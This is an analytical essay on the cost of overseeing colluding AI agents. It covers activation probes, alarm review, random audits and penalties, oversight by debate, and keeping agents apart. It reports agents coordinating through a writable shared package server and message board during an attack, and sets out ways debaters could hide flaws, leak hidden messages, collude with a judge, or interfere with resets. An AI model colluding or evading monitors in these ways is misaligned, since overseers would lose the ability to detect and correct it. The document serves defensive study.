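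By October 2026, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Limiting full coverage to the most capable models saves money, but the rule, taken literally, could leave out GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that took part in the July attack. OpenAI may well monitor such models anyway, since it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

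### Access to internal states

An activation probe needs almost no extra computation. As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two calculations per parameter for each token, so Qwen3-32B does about 64 billion. Applying a probe to 5,120 activations in each of five layers takes about 51,000 calculations, less than a millionth as many. This makes it practical to check everything an agent writes. OpenAI's probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates, according to *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough*.

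Storing the activations is more expensive. Qwen3-32B produces about 330,000 of them per token across its 64 layers. At two bytes each, a 1,000-token message takes up about 0.66 GB. The raw activations from the few thousand short discussions in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments take up about 120 GB. An overseer can save only the probe's scores, but would then have to rerun the model on the old transcripts to try a better probe.

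Many overseers cannot get the activations. Mohsin and Rahman point out that their probes need every agent's internal state, so customers cannot use them on closed models available only through an API (a connection for other software). A company that runs its hiring committee on such a model has to rely on the developer's monitoring or switch to an openly available model that may be worse at the job.

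Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30.

### Delay and lost performance

A monitor can hold each action until the check is finished. If a check takes five seconds, a committee that exchanges 20 messages loses less than two minutes. An agent that uses tools 1,000 times loses 83 minutes, which would be a serious delay on a four-hour task.

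Checking actions afterwards avoids the delay, but the agents keep working until the check is done. The agents on OpenAI's internal board sent about 560 messages and files an hour on average. Even if OpenAI met its 30-minute targets for notifying staff and deciding whether to pause, a similar group could send several hundred more before anyone stopped it. A sensible compromise is to check risky actions, such as using new credentials or writing to an outside server, before they happen and the rest afterwards.

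Putting safeguards in place can cause longer delays. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested the security of its research systems. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. But monitoring was only part of the reason, since OpenAI was also responding to test results suggesting that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

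Rewording or blocking messages has drawbacks even when every agent is honest. In the loan experiment described earlier, heavy rewording garbled some of the applicants' financial details. Idowu and colleagues warn that strict measures against coordination could also make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should, but they don't quantify this effect.

Without such a figure, an overseer can still work out how small the loss must be for a measure to be worthwhile. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is collusive. A measure that affects every episode is worthwhile only if collusion does at least about 10,000 times as much damage as the measure does to an honest episode. In the hiring example, choosing the weaker applicant lowers the result from 10 to 7. Even if rewording prevented every pact, it would be worthwhile only if it lowered an honest committee's result by less than 0.0003 points. Rewording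 is much easier to justify for agents that control servers or large sums of money.

### Paying people to check alarms

Suppose an overseer monitors a million episodes, of which 100 are collusive. It uses Mohsin and Rahman's probe trained on agents' own choices, which catches 45% of collusive episodes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe flags 45 collusive episodes and 9,999 honest ones, so about one flagged episode in 223 is collusive. If each flagged episode takes ten minutes to check, review takes about 1,670 hours, close to a year's work for one person.

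The probe's recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% was 0.24, which gives the overseer a choice:

| False-alarm rate | Collusive episodes caught | False alarms | Hours of review | Hours per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 9,999 | 1,674 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 1,000 | 171 | 7 |

The looser threshold catches 21 more coalitions, and each additional one requires about 72 extra hours of review. That is too much time to spend avoiding a slightly worse hire, but worthwhile if it prevents another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

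The actual workload could easily be several times higher. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a different probe to a new task without adjusting its threshold, the probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to between 2.5% and 4%. In this example, those rates would mean 4,200 to 6,700 hours of review. Resetting the threshold using honest episodes would fix this with fairly little effort, provided the overseer notices the problem.

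Ten minutes per alarm may also be far too short. A reviewer can read a four-round committee discussion in that time, but not the transcript of an agent that has worked for days. At two hours per alarm, the review would take about 20,000 hours.

Reviewers may also stop expecting to find anything. Someone who checks 48 alarms a day would find a real case about once a working week. OpenAI's staff received a real alert on 27 June 2026 and let the run continue, although nothing suggests that fatigue was the cause.

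These numbers depend heavily on how common collusion is. If 1% of the million episodes were collusive, the probe would flag 4,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so almost a third of its alarms would be real. Collusion may have been roughly this common in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 of them used the message board. Alarms are therefore most trustworthy when collusion is widespread, which is also when the overseer is most likely to notice it in other ways.

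### Cheap screens before expensive ones

An overseer can save much of the reviewers' time by having a more careful AI investigator examine each alarm first. Suppose the investigator costs $1 per episode, confirms 80% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest ones. Because the investigator removes most false alarms, the overseer can also afford a looser threshold on the probe. The third row assumes that the probe would catch 70% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

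| System | Collusive episodes caught | False alarms for people to check | Hours of human review | Cost of AI investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 1% | 45 | 9,999 | 1,674 | $0 |
| Probe at 1%, then investigator | 36 | 500 | 89 | about $10,000 |
| Probe at 5%, then investigator | 56 | 2,500 | 426 | about $50,000 |

The version with the looser threshold catches more collusion than the probe alone and needs about a quarter as much human review. Running the investigator on every episode would cost $1 million.

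The investigator may do worse than this, because the honest episodes it receives are the ones that already look suspicious. Honest agents that coordinate in private, for example, could easily look suspicious to the investigator. If it wrongly confirmed 25% of the honest episodes that the probe flagged at the 1% threshold, people would spend 423 hours on review instead of 89, though the investigator would still save a lot of review time.

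OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Any layer can miss a real case. If a case had to go through all five, and each correctly handled 90% of the real cases that reached it, only 59% of real cases would get a proper response.

Developers should publish how many simulated attacks get past the whole monitoring system. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks, but not how many of those flags reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which means little if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

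### The cost of one investigation

Serious cases can be expensive to investigate. Wijk and colleagues used an estimated $400,000 in API credits, which pay for running AI models, during a six-day investigation of OpenAI's internal message board at the company. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments and for analysis of the message board.

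Investigating the 10,044 alarms in the earlier example at $300 each would cost about $3 million. An overseer can afford these investigations only after other checks have removed nearly all the false alarms.

The $400,000 excludes the investigators' own time, OpenAI's separate investigation and whatever Hugging Face spent on its response. METR received the credits free and took no payment from OpenAI. The six days on site were spread over visits between 29 July and 16 August, and the report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

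Even at this price, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". If each of these very long transcripts took eight hours to read, one person would need about 10,400 hours, or five to six years of full-time work, to read them all. More money could have paid for more readers, but probably not enough to finish in time to be useful.

### Random audits

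An overseer that lacks the resources to check every episode can check some at random and penalise any collusion it finds. The aim is to make the expected penalty for colluding larger than the expected gain.

Suppose an agent gains *g* from collusion that goes unnoticed and loses *L* if the overseer catches it, both compared with honest work. The overseer audits a share *q* of episodes, and an audit detects collusion with probability *d*. It therefore catches a coalition with probability *qd*, and colluding earns the agent an average of

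(1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdL*

This is zero or less when

*qd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 9, the overseer has to catch at least 10% of collusion. With a detection chance of 0.45, it must audit 0.10/0.45, or about 22% of episodes. The answer changes a great deal with the penalty:

| Penalty, if the gain is 1 | Share of collusion to catch | Share to audit if *d* = 0.45 | Share to audit if *d* = 0.9 |
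|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Impossible | 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 44% | 22% |
| 9 | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

If audits detect collusion 45% of the time, they deter it only if the penalty is at least 1.22 times the gain. This makes them a poor defence against a coalition that needs to succeed only once. If the gain were 100 and the penalty 9, the overseer would have to catch 92% of collusion to deter it.

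Penalising honest agents by mistake weakens the incentive to be honest, but only slightly here. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the required share of audits rises from 22.2% to 22.7%.

Auditing 22% of the million episodes would cut the review work from about 1,670 hours to 370. But if the agents colluded anyway, the audits would catch only about 10 of the 100 coalitions. Random audits save money only if the threat of a penalty deters collusion, and agents must not be able to tell which episodes the overseer will audit. They also make more sense for expensive checks than for probes, which cost so little that the overseer might as well run them on every episode.

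### When a penalty means anything to an agent

For an agent in training, a penalty is a lower score, which makes the penalised behaviour less likely whether or not the agent knows about the audits. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Chica's team penalised a program whenever its price rose above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as they increased the penalty.

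Prices were visible in that experiment, so the programs could not escape the penalty by hiding them. But the earlier experiments with penalised reasoning showed that language models can learn to hide what they are doing, which lowers *d* in the audit formula. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, a fall in *d* from 0.45 to 0.10 would force the overseer to audit everything. If *d* fell any further, even that would not be enough.

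Once training has ended, a penalty no longer changes the model itself, so it can influence an agent only if the agent knows about it and the penalty threatens something the agent is trying to achieve. Idowu and colleagues suggest penalties such as taking away an agent's tools, restricting its messages or excluding it from valuable transactions. An agent has something to lose from these when it is halfway through a long task, but not when it has nearly finished.

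The "poisoned" agents on OpenAI's message board expected to fail whatever they did, so *L* was close to zero for them, and the overseer would have had to catch nearly all the collusion to deter them. Warnings of a penalty may have some effect on other agents. In Vaid's experiments, fewer agents copied the cheat when told in the record that an audit had penalised the cheater, but most still did.

A penalty meant to last beyond one task, such as a bad reputation, may not follow an agent because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, developers can copy, modify or restart it at almost no cost. It is also unclear which copy deserves the penalty when several contributed to the outcome.

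Penalising the company that deployed the agents avoids some of these difficulties, because a company keeps its identity and has money to lose. The penalty would also give the company a reason to pay for monitoring. Idowu and colleagues worry that this could be unfair when nobody programmed the agents to collude. That objection is weaker if the company was warned about the problem and did nothing.

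### Whether cheaper AI makes monitoring cheap

Falling AI prices make it cheaper to read each message, but they also encourage companies to run more agents. If the price of computation falls to a tenth and agents do ten times as much work, the total bill stays the same. A monitor that costs 20% as much as the agents' computing will still cost 20% if both become cheaper at the same rate. That share falls only if the monitor can use a cheaper model or read less.

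The hours of human review, by contrast, grow with the number of episodes. With ten times as many episodes, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100,000 false alarms and 16,700 hours of review. The overseer could keep the workload near its old level by lowering the rate to 0.1%, but the probe would then catch only 240 of 1,000 coalitions and miss 760, compared with 55 missed when there were a tenth as many episodes.

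Cheaper AI investigators could take over much of this review, which is probably the best reason to expect costs to fall. But they would have to be much more reliable than the agents Wijk and colleagues used. They would also depend on the evidence the monitored agents leave behind, and that evidence may become less useful.

The OpenAI paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve the second. The paper calls these measures imperfect but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. If each message contained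 a tenth as much evidence, a monitor would have to read about ten times as many to reach the same verdict, which could cancel out a tenfold fall in the price per message.

Agents already produce a large amount of work to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). If checking the work takes 5% as long as doing it, each employee would spend about an hour and a quarter a day on checking. At ten times that ratio, checking would take more than a day and a half for every day the employee works.

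## What collusion does to oversight by debate

Debate is an oversight method that could reduce this checking. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone decides which made the better case. The method relies on each debater to expose the other's mistakes, so it can fail badly if both leave some mistakes unmentioned.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions that people find too hard to judge directly. Two debaters each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The winner earns the reward, so training strengthens whatever helped it win. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

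Suppose two debaters, X and Y, advise a company on which applicant to hire. X recommends the second applicant, and Y replies that this applicant's main reference comes from a relative. The judge might not have thought to check that, but can easily do so once Y points it out. If X has a good answer, the debate continues until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can see who wins when another champion tries to refute it. The comparison works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

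In the experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was. The judge, another program, saw only six pixels. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The researchers had assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, so the experiment could not show what happens when both debaters hide the truth from the judge.

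### Why the rewards have to be opposed

If X wins a debate with probability *p*, Y wins with probability 1 − *p*. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which develops a more efficient version of debate, defines the two debaters' payoffs as these probabilities.

Suppose X and Y have each given an answer with a hidden flaw, and each has noticed the other's. If only one flaw comes out, the debater who exposed it wins 90% of the time. Otherwise they are evenly matched:

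| | Y stays silent | Y exposes X's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **X stays silent** | X 0.5, Y 0.5 | X 0.1, Y 0.9 |
| **X exposes Y's flaw** | X 0.9, Y 0.1 | X 0.5, Y 0.5 |

X and Y each win 40 percentage points more often by speaking up, whatever the other does. If they agreed to stay silent, each would get 0.5, the same as if both spoke. Taking turns to win would only share out a fixed number of wins, whereas firms that rig bids can profit from taking turns because the customer pays more each time. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about repeated debates, where remembering past rounds does not change the best strategy.

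Hiding the truth also requires both debaters to cooperate, since either may be able to expose it alone. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simplified debate in which each statement reveals one true fact and the judge draws the right conclusion from it. If each debater has at least one turn for every fact the answer depends on, either can reveal them all.

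### A small change that makes silence pay

Opposed rewards encourage some bad behaviour too. Kovařík and Carey point out that debaters have reasons to confuse the judge or stall. If a confused judge declares a draw and splits the reward, a debater with a 20% chance of winning would do much better by causing confusion. A designer might therefore make both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused.

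In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík argues that this kind of well-meant change could break debate. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose X wins half the time if it stays silent. If X mentions the flaw, it wins 55% of the debates in which the judge is not confused:

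| | X's average reward | Y's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X stays silent | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| X mentions the flaw, and confusion is a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.0 |
| X mentions the flaw, and confusion means both lose | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

Under the new rule, if X doesn't mention a fatal flaw, X does slightly better and Y does much better. This is tacit collusion, and it conceals the flaws that are hardest to explain, which a judge is least likely to find alone.

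Rewarding both debaters when both seem honest has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected this idea because a judge with no independent way to recognise honesty could reward both for telling consistent lies.

### What cooperative formats offer

The argument for opposed rewards would be easier to accept if competitive debate worked better in practice. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared it with a cooperative format on 620 expert-level questions. For each question, they used two models that disagreed, only one of which was right. In the debates, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the cooperative format, the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers. A much weaker model then gave the final verdict:

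| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each model's argument, written separately | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate did badly, given that a judge who tossed a coin between the two models' answers would have been right 50% of the time. The cooperative result also isn't as good as it looks, because always choosing the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%.

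Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. Its average advantage was 21 percentage points for one pair of models and 4 for the other. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with the second pair, debate led by about 3 points.

Colluding models could easily exploit the cooperative format, because they would only have to agree on a false answer. In the experiment, the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and they say that dishonest models would threaten both formats about equally. This seems to understate the risk of the cooperative format, since opposed rewards at least give one model a reason to object. But the experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers told the models to compete or cooperate but did not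 train them with either kind of reward.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. They tested three formats, in which the models tried to win, to reach a consensus, or to give the judge accurate information that the other model had missed. One of the two models also acted as the judge. The scores below are out of 100, averaged over ten runs, and give extra weight to catching mistakes:

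| Models (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Models that collaborated scored 12 to 37 points higher than models that competed, but less than 3 points higher than the better model working alone, and in one case they scored lower than that model. The competitive debaters often invented evidence or sounded more certain than they should have. The models seeking consensus tended to repeat each other and drop useful disagreements.

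Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for collaboration. They show that competitive debaters can settle into "babbling", where nothing they write helps the judge, while collaborative debaters can only help. However, the proof compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcome of collaboration. It also defines collaborative debaters as ones that aim to inform the judge, which rules out collusion by assumption.

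How much debate helps also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068).

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) may help explain such differences. On coding and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique, with no rebuttals, provided most of the benefit. Dropping the rebuttals would give two colluding models fewer chances to signal to each other, but the critic could still not report a flaw it had found.

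These studies make a fairly good case for cooperation when the models are honest and the judge is weak, but they provide very little evidence about models that collude. The same is true of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, where Elo is used for ratings, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about ten times as many points as the opponent. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other kinds of oversight. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters oppose each other, and warn that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

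### Where opposed rewards fall short

Training can only reward a move that a debater tries. In the first payoff table, breaking a pact of silence raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, but this has no effect if neither debater ever breaks it. Suppose training lasts for a million debates, and each debater has a one in ten million chance of breaking the pact in each debate. The chance that either ever breaks it is about 18%. If each had a one in ten thousand chance, they would break it about 200 times in total, and training would probably end the pact.

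Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters so that they are equally strong. But if the network tends not to point out certain flaws, both debaters share that tendency.

Debaters may also have aims other than winning. Suppose X and Y each value keeping both flaws hidden at *v*, on the same scale as the reward. If Y stays silent, X gets 0.5 + *v* for staying silent too and 0.9 for speaking up, so the pact can hold if *v* is above 0.4. An agent that wanted flawed code to pass review might value silence that much. An agent that cared equally about both copies' rewards would have no reason to prefer exposing its opponent, because the two rewards add up to 1 whoever wins.

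Even debaters with opposite aims can cooperate if they hold different beliefs. In the discussion below *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík imagines finding what he thinks is a piece of chocolate. Somebody who hates him and believes it is poison will agree that he should eat it. Kovařík had assumed that the debaters would be copies, which would eliminate most cases like this. But copies can also coordinate more easily, so using them could increase the risk of collusion.

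Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, which involves a similar trade-off. This would make deliberate lies easy to notice, but it would also give colluding debaters a channel that the judge could not read.

Collusion could also include the judge. People don't have time to judge every debate in training, so developers would train a model to predict human verdicts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that this simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Giving the debaters opposed rewards does little to prevent this. If the judge secretly favours one debater, the other still has a reason to look for its opponent's mistakes, but exposing them will not help it win.

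Developers can have people judge some of the same debates and compare their verdicts with the AI judge's. If the AI judge cheats in one debate in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 debates has a 37% chance of including no cheating, and any cheating it does include may look like an honest mistake. Using a judge too weak to scheme may be a better safeguard. This could work because, as Irving and colleagues argue, judging a debate should take less ability than taking part in one. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing the judge's capacity for deception, but they say it is an open question whether an argument based on such tests would work for a very capable judge.

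### What exploration guarantees would add

Buhl and colleagues outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI research agent trained through debate. Debaters could avoid certain moves so that training never reinforces them. To address this, the safety case would require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing out on large rewards by leaving strategies untried.

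In the pact between X and Y, either debater could win 40 percentage points more often by speaking up. An overseer with evidence that neither could make such a gain could therefore rule out the pact without knowing the debaters' motives or defining scheming. This makes looking for such gains more promising in principle than trying to recognise collusion from messages or activations.

Nobody yet knows how to get such a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas:

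- Train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many replies from a trusted model and see how much better the best ones do.
- Use the debater's internal workings to predict whether training stopped at the best strategy or at a failure to explore.
- Look for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward.
- Study models deliberately built to avoid exploring.
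- Freeze one debater and train the other harder against it.

Under the last idea, Y would get extra training while X stayed frozen. If Y learned to expose X's flaw, X's share of wins would fall from 50% to 10%, which would reveal the pact. But Y might still avoid exposing the flaw during the extra training. The second idea might also fail, because the trusted model could be too weak to find the flaw. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic about this research but call the missing guarantee a "major gap" in their argument.

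A guarantee would also help only if the debaters were rewarded for the right behavior. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, their best strategy is to stay silent about a flaw that is hard to explain. They would do so even after exploring every option, and the guarantee would not rule this out. It also would not rule out bad strategies that a biased judge rewards.

The safety case also assumes that errors in separate runs do not add up. Suppose an agent makes one bad move in every 1,000, and each run has 1,000 moves. If sabotaging a research project takes ten bad moves, a single run is very unlikely to contain enough, but ten coordinated runs would contain about ten. Buhl and colleagues would reset the agent and its data centre after every run to prevent such coordination. They acknowledge that the agents might interfere with the reset, or coordinate without any contact because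 they are based on the same system.

### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

Debaters can mislead an overseer even when every statement is accurate and the right side wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody had debated.

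Opposed rewards give a debater little reason to object to a hidden suggestion in the other's argument, because the suggestion does not affect who wins. The suggestion could also be a message to another agent that reads the transcript.

Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical version of debate, where one debater reports a probability each round and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. The first debater nudges all its reports up or down, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. Small enough nudges barely change who wins, but together they reveal the fact. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the nudge and *T* is the number of rounds, until nothing is left to reveal. A nudge half the size therefore needs about four times as many rounds to reveal as much.

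The paper proves only a slow leak. In the simplest case, the result is guaranteed to stay almost unchanged only if the nudges are smaller than 1/2,400. Ignoring constant factors, revealing one fact with nudges of that size would take almost six million rounds. Ordinary debates could leak much faster, because a debater choosing words and evidence has far more freedom than one reporting probabilities, but the paper does not measure this.

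The proposed remedy lets the second debater also challenge a steady drift across many rounds. In the simplest case, catching nudges of 1/2,400 requires comparing 256 rounds, and catching nudges half that size requires 1,024. An honest debater with a correct claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while one that nudged its reports would win less than 1% of the time. This works because the second debater can now win by exposing the drift, but the judge has to do more checking.

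### When an argument gives collusion away

Two debaters can also fix the result by agreeing that one will lose on purpose. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) studies this in a formal game where players take turns adding arguments to a common pool. After each turn, the pool must support the side of the player who just moved, and a player who cannot achieve this loses. A player can lose deliberately by adding an unnecessary argument that undermines its own best later reply.

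Maher proposes a rule that players may add only the arguments they need. The rule doesn't disadvantage honest players, since he proves that an unnecessary argument never improves a player's chances. Under this rule, planning a rigged game that looks honest belongs to a harder class of computational problems than playing honestly. This result is encouraging, but it describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, so a short debate could still be easy to rig.

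No rule can expose every fixed game. Sometimes a player has two reasonable moves, one winning and one losing. An honest player might have chosen either, so the losing move doesn't prove collusion. Maher concludes that collusion appears to be detectable only when the rules leave one possible winner.

An overseer usually holds a debate because it doesn't know which side should win, so this condition will rarely apply where debate is most useful. It applies better to test questions with known answers, provided the debaters cannot recognise them as tests.

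### What watching the debaters costs

Debate already takes a fair amount of compute. The collaborative format that Chen and colleagues tested used about as many tokens as asking one model the same question 14 times. A monitor that checks the transcript for suspicious messages adds little to that total.

If both debaters agree to stay silent about a flaw, the transcript contains nothing suspicious. A monitor would have to find the flaw itself, so it would need to be roughly as capable as a debater. Adding a third model to do this would take about half as much computing as the two debaters already use. Testing whether the debaters passed up better moves takes more computing. If a developer sampled 15 alternatives to every statement, the debaters would write 16 times as much. Doing this for a random 5% of debates would increase their writing by 75%.

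People would then have to work out why the debaters had missed each flaw. Suppose the third model checks 10,000 debates and finds 1,000 flaws, of which honest debaters missed 200 and colluding debaters agreed to stay silent about another 10. At two hours each, investigating those 210 cases would take 420 hours, about a quarter of the time people would need to judge all 10,000 debates at ten minutes each. The investigators might still be unable to tell the 10 cases from the 200, because an agent that keeps quiet about a flaw leaves the same transcript as one that never noticed it.

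If a single critique provides most of the benefit of debate, an overseer could drop the rebuttals and instead run a second critic that never sees the first one's work. If each critic independently missed 20% of flaws, both would miss only 4%. Copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the second critic should preferably be a different model.

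## Making collusion harder to sustain

An overseer can avoid some of the cost of monitoring by arranging the agents' work so that a pact is hard to form or not worth keeping. Governments have long tried to do this to cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort their methods into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents:

| Against cartels | Against colluding agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
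| Fines, bans and prison | Lower scores, fewer tools, exclusion | A developer can relaunch a punished agent as a new one |
| Immunity for the first member to confess | Immunity or a bounty for the first agent to report | False reports |
| Audits and statistical screens | Monitors and random audits | Honest agents often act alike |
| Sealed bids, less public information, new competitors | One-off decisions, restricted messages, changing groups | Honest agents also find it harder to cooperate |
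| Independent observers and staff rotation | Outside audits, rotating monitors, a human-operated shutdown | People cannot follow millions of interactions a day |

Changing the design of a market can make collusion harder to sustain without punishing anyone. When the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements, it made them stop publishing non-binding price plans. In France, three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, and then launched their own low-cost brands.

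The overseer of a group of AI agents has far more control than a regulator, because the overseer can often decide what each agent reads and which other agents it interacts with.

### Keeping agents apart

In July 2026, OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but they shared a package server that they could write to. Any service that one agent can write to and another can read may let them pass messages. The overseer can give each agent its own copy of such a service or make the shared one read-only. This takes some engineering and storage, but honest agents lose very little, since they only needed the server to download software. It probably offers the best trade-off of all the preventive measures.

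Blocking messages that agents need for their work does more harm than blocking messages they don't need. Suppose each agent on a five-member hiring committee picks the better applicant 80% of the time on its own. If they vote independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If discussion would raise that to 97%, separating the members lowers every honest committee's accuracy by about three percentage points.

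If B and D always vote for the weaker applicant, the committee chooses the stronger one only when the other three members are all right, which happens 51% of the time. Even if the pact would always succeed when members can talk to each other, separating them is worthwhile only if at least one committee in 19 contains such a pact. Separation also doesn't stop B and D from voting together if they arrive with the same instructions or habits.

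Milder restrictions keep some of the benefits of discussion. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting messages to what the task needs, hiding agents' identities, and delaying or averaging the feedback agents get about each other. They warn that agents may still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions.

Shortening messages is a weak restriction on its own. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), an overseer scored sellers' messages for collusion, and the punishment was a permanent limit of five characters per message for every seller. Five ordinary letters allow almost 12 million combinations, far more than two sellers need to settle on a price.

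### Limiting repeated contact

Many pacts depend on the threat of retaliation, which means little to agents that will never meet again. In the earlier pricing example, two sellers each earned 10 a round at the high price and 6 at the low one, and a seller that undercut its rival earned 15 in that round. Suppose the rival retaliates with low prices for as long as the two keep meeting, and *r* is the chance that they meet again after each round. Undercutting pays when

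15 + 6*r*/(1 − *r*) > 10/(1 − *r*)

This is true when *r* is below 5/9, or about 56%. If the overseer pairs ten sellers at random each round, a seller has only an 11% chance of meeting the same rival in the next round.

Shuffling partners works less well if agents can tell each other who broke a pact. A shared message board, for example, would let strangers punish an agent for what it did to another agent. Shuffling also helps little if agents keep prices high out of habit, as some of the simulated financial traders did, because every new partner may have the same habit.

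Shuffling also hinders honest agents. A programmer agent that joins halfway through a project has to learn what its predecessor knew, and passing on notes recreates some of the contact the overseer wanted to prevent. Shuffling suits short, separate jobs such as bids or reviews much better than long projects.

### What a written ban achieves

The simplest measure is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested this on agents trying to maximise profit. Two agents each ran a firm and decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by each taking over the market for one product. The agents could see the last 30 rounds and keep notes but could not exchange messages, so any collusion was tacit.

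The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, nothing restrained the agents. In the second, their written instructions banned collusion and dividing the market, but nothing enforced the ban. In the third, a program checked the public record for signs of collusion and imposed penalties that had been disclosed to the agents. These began with a warning and rose to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then to temporary suspension. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

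Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated each run from 0 to 4 by how much further the firms had divided the market than competing firms would. A run counted as severe if, for example, concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
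| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

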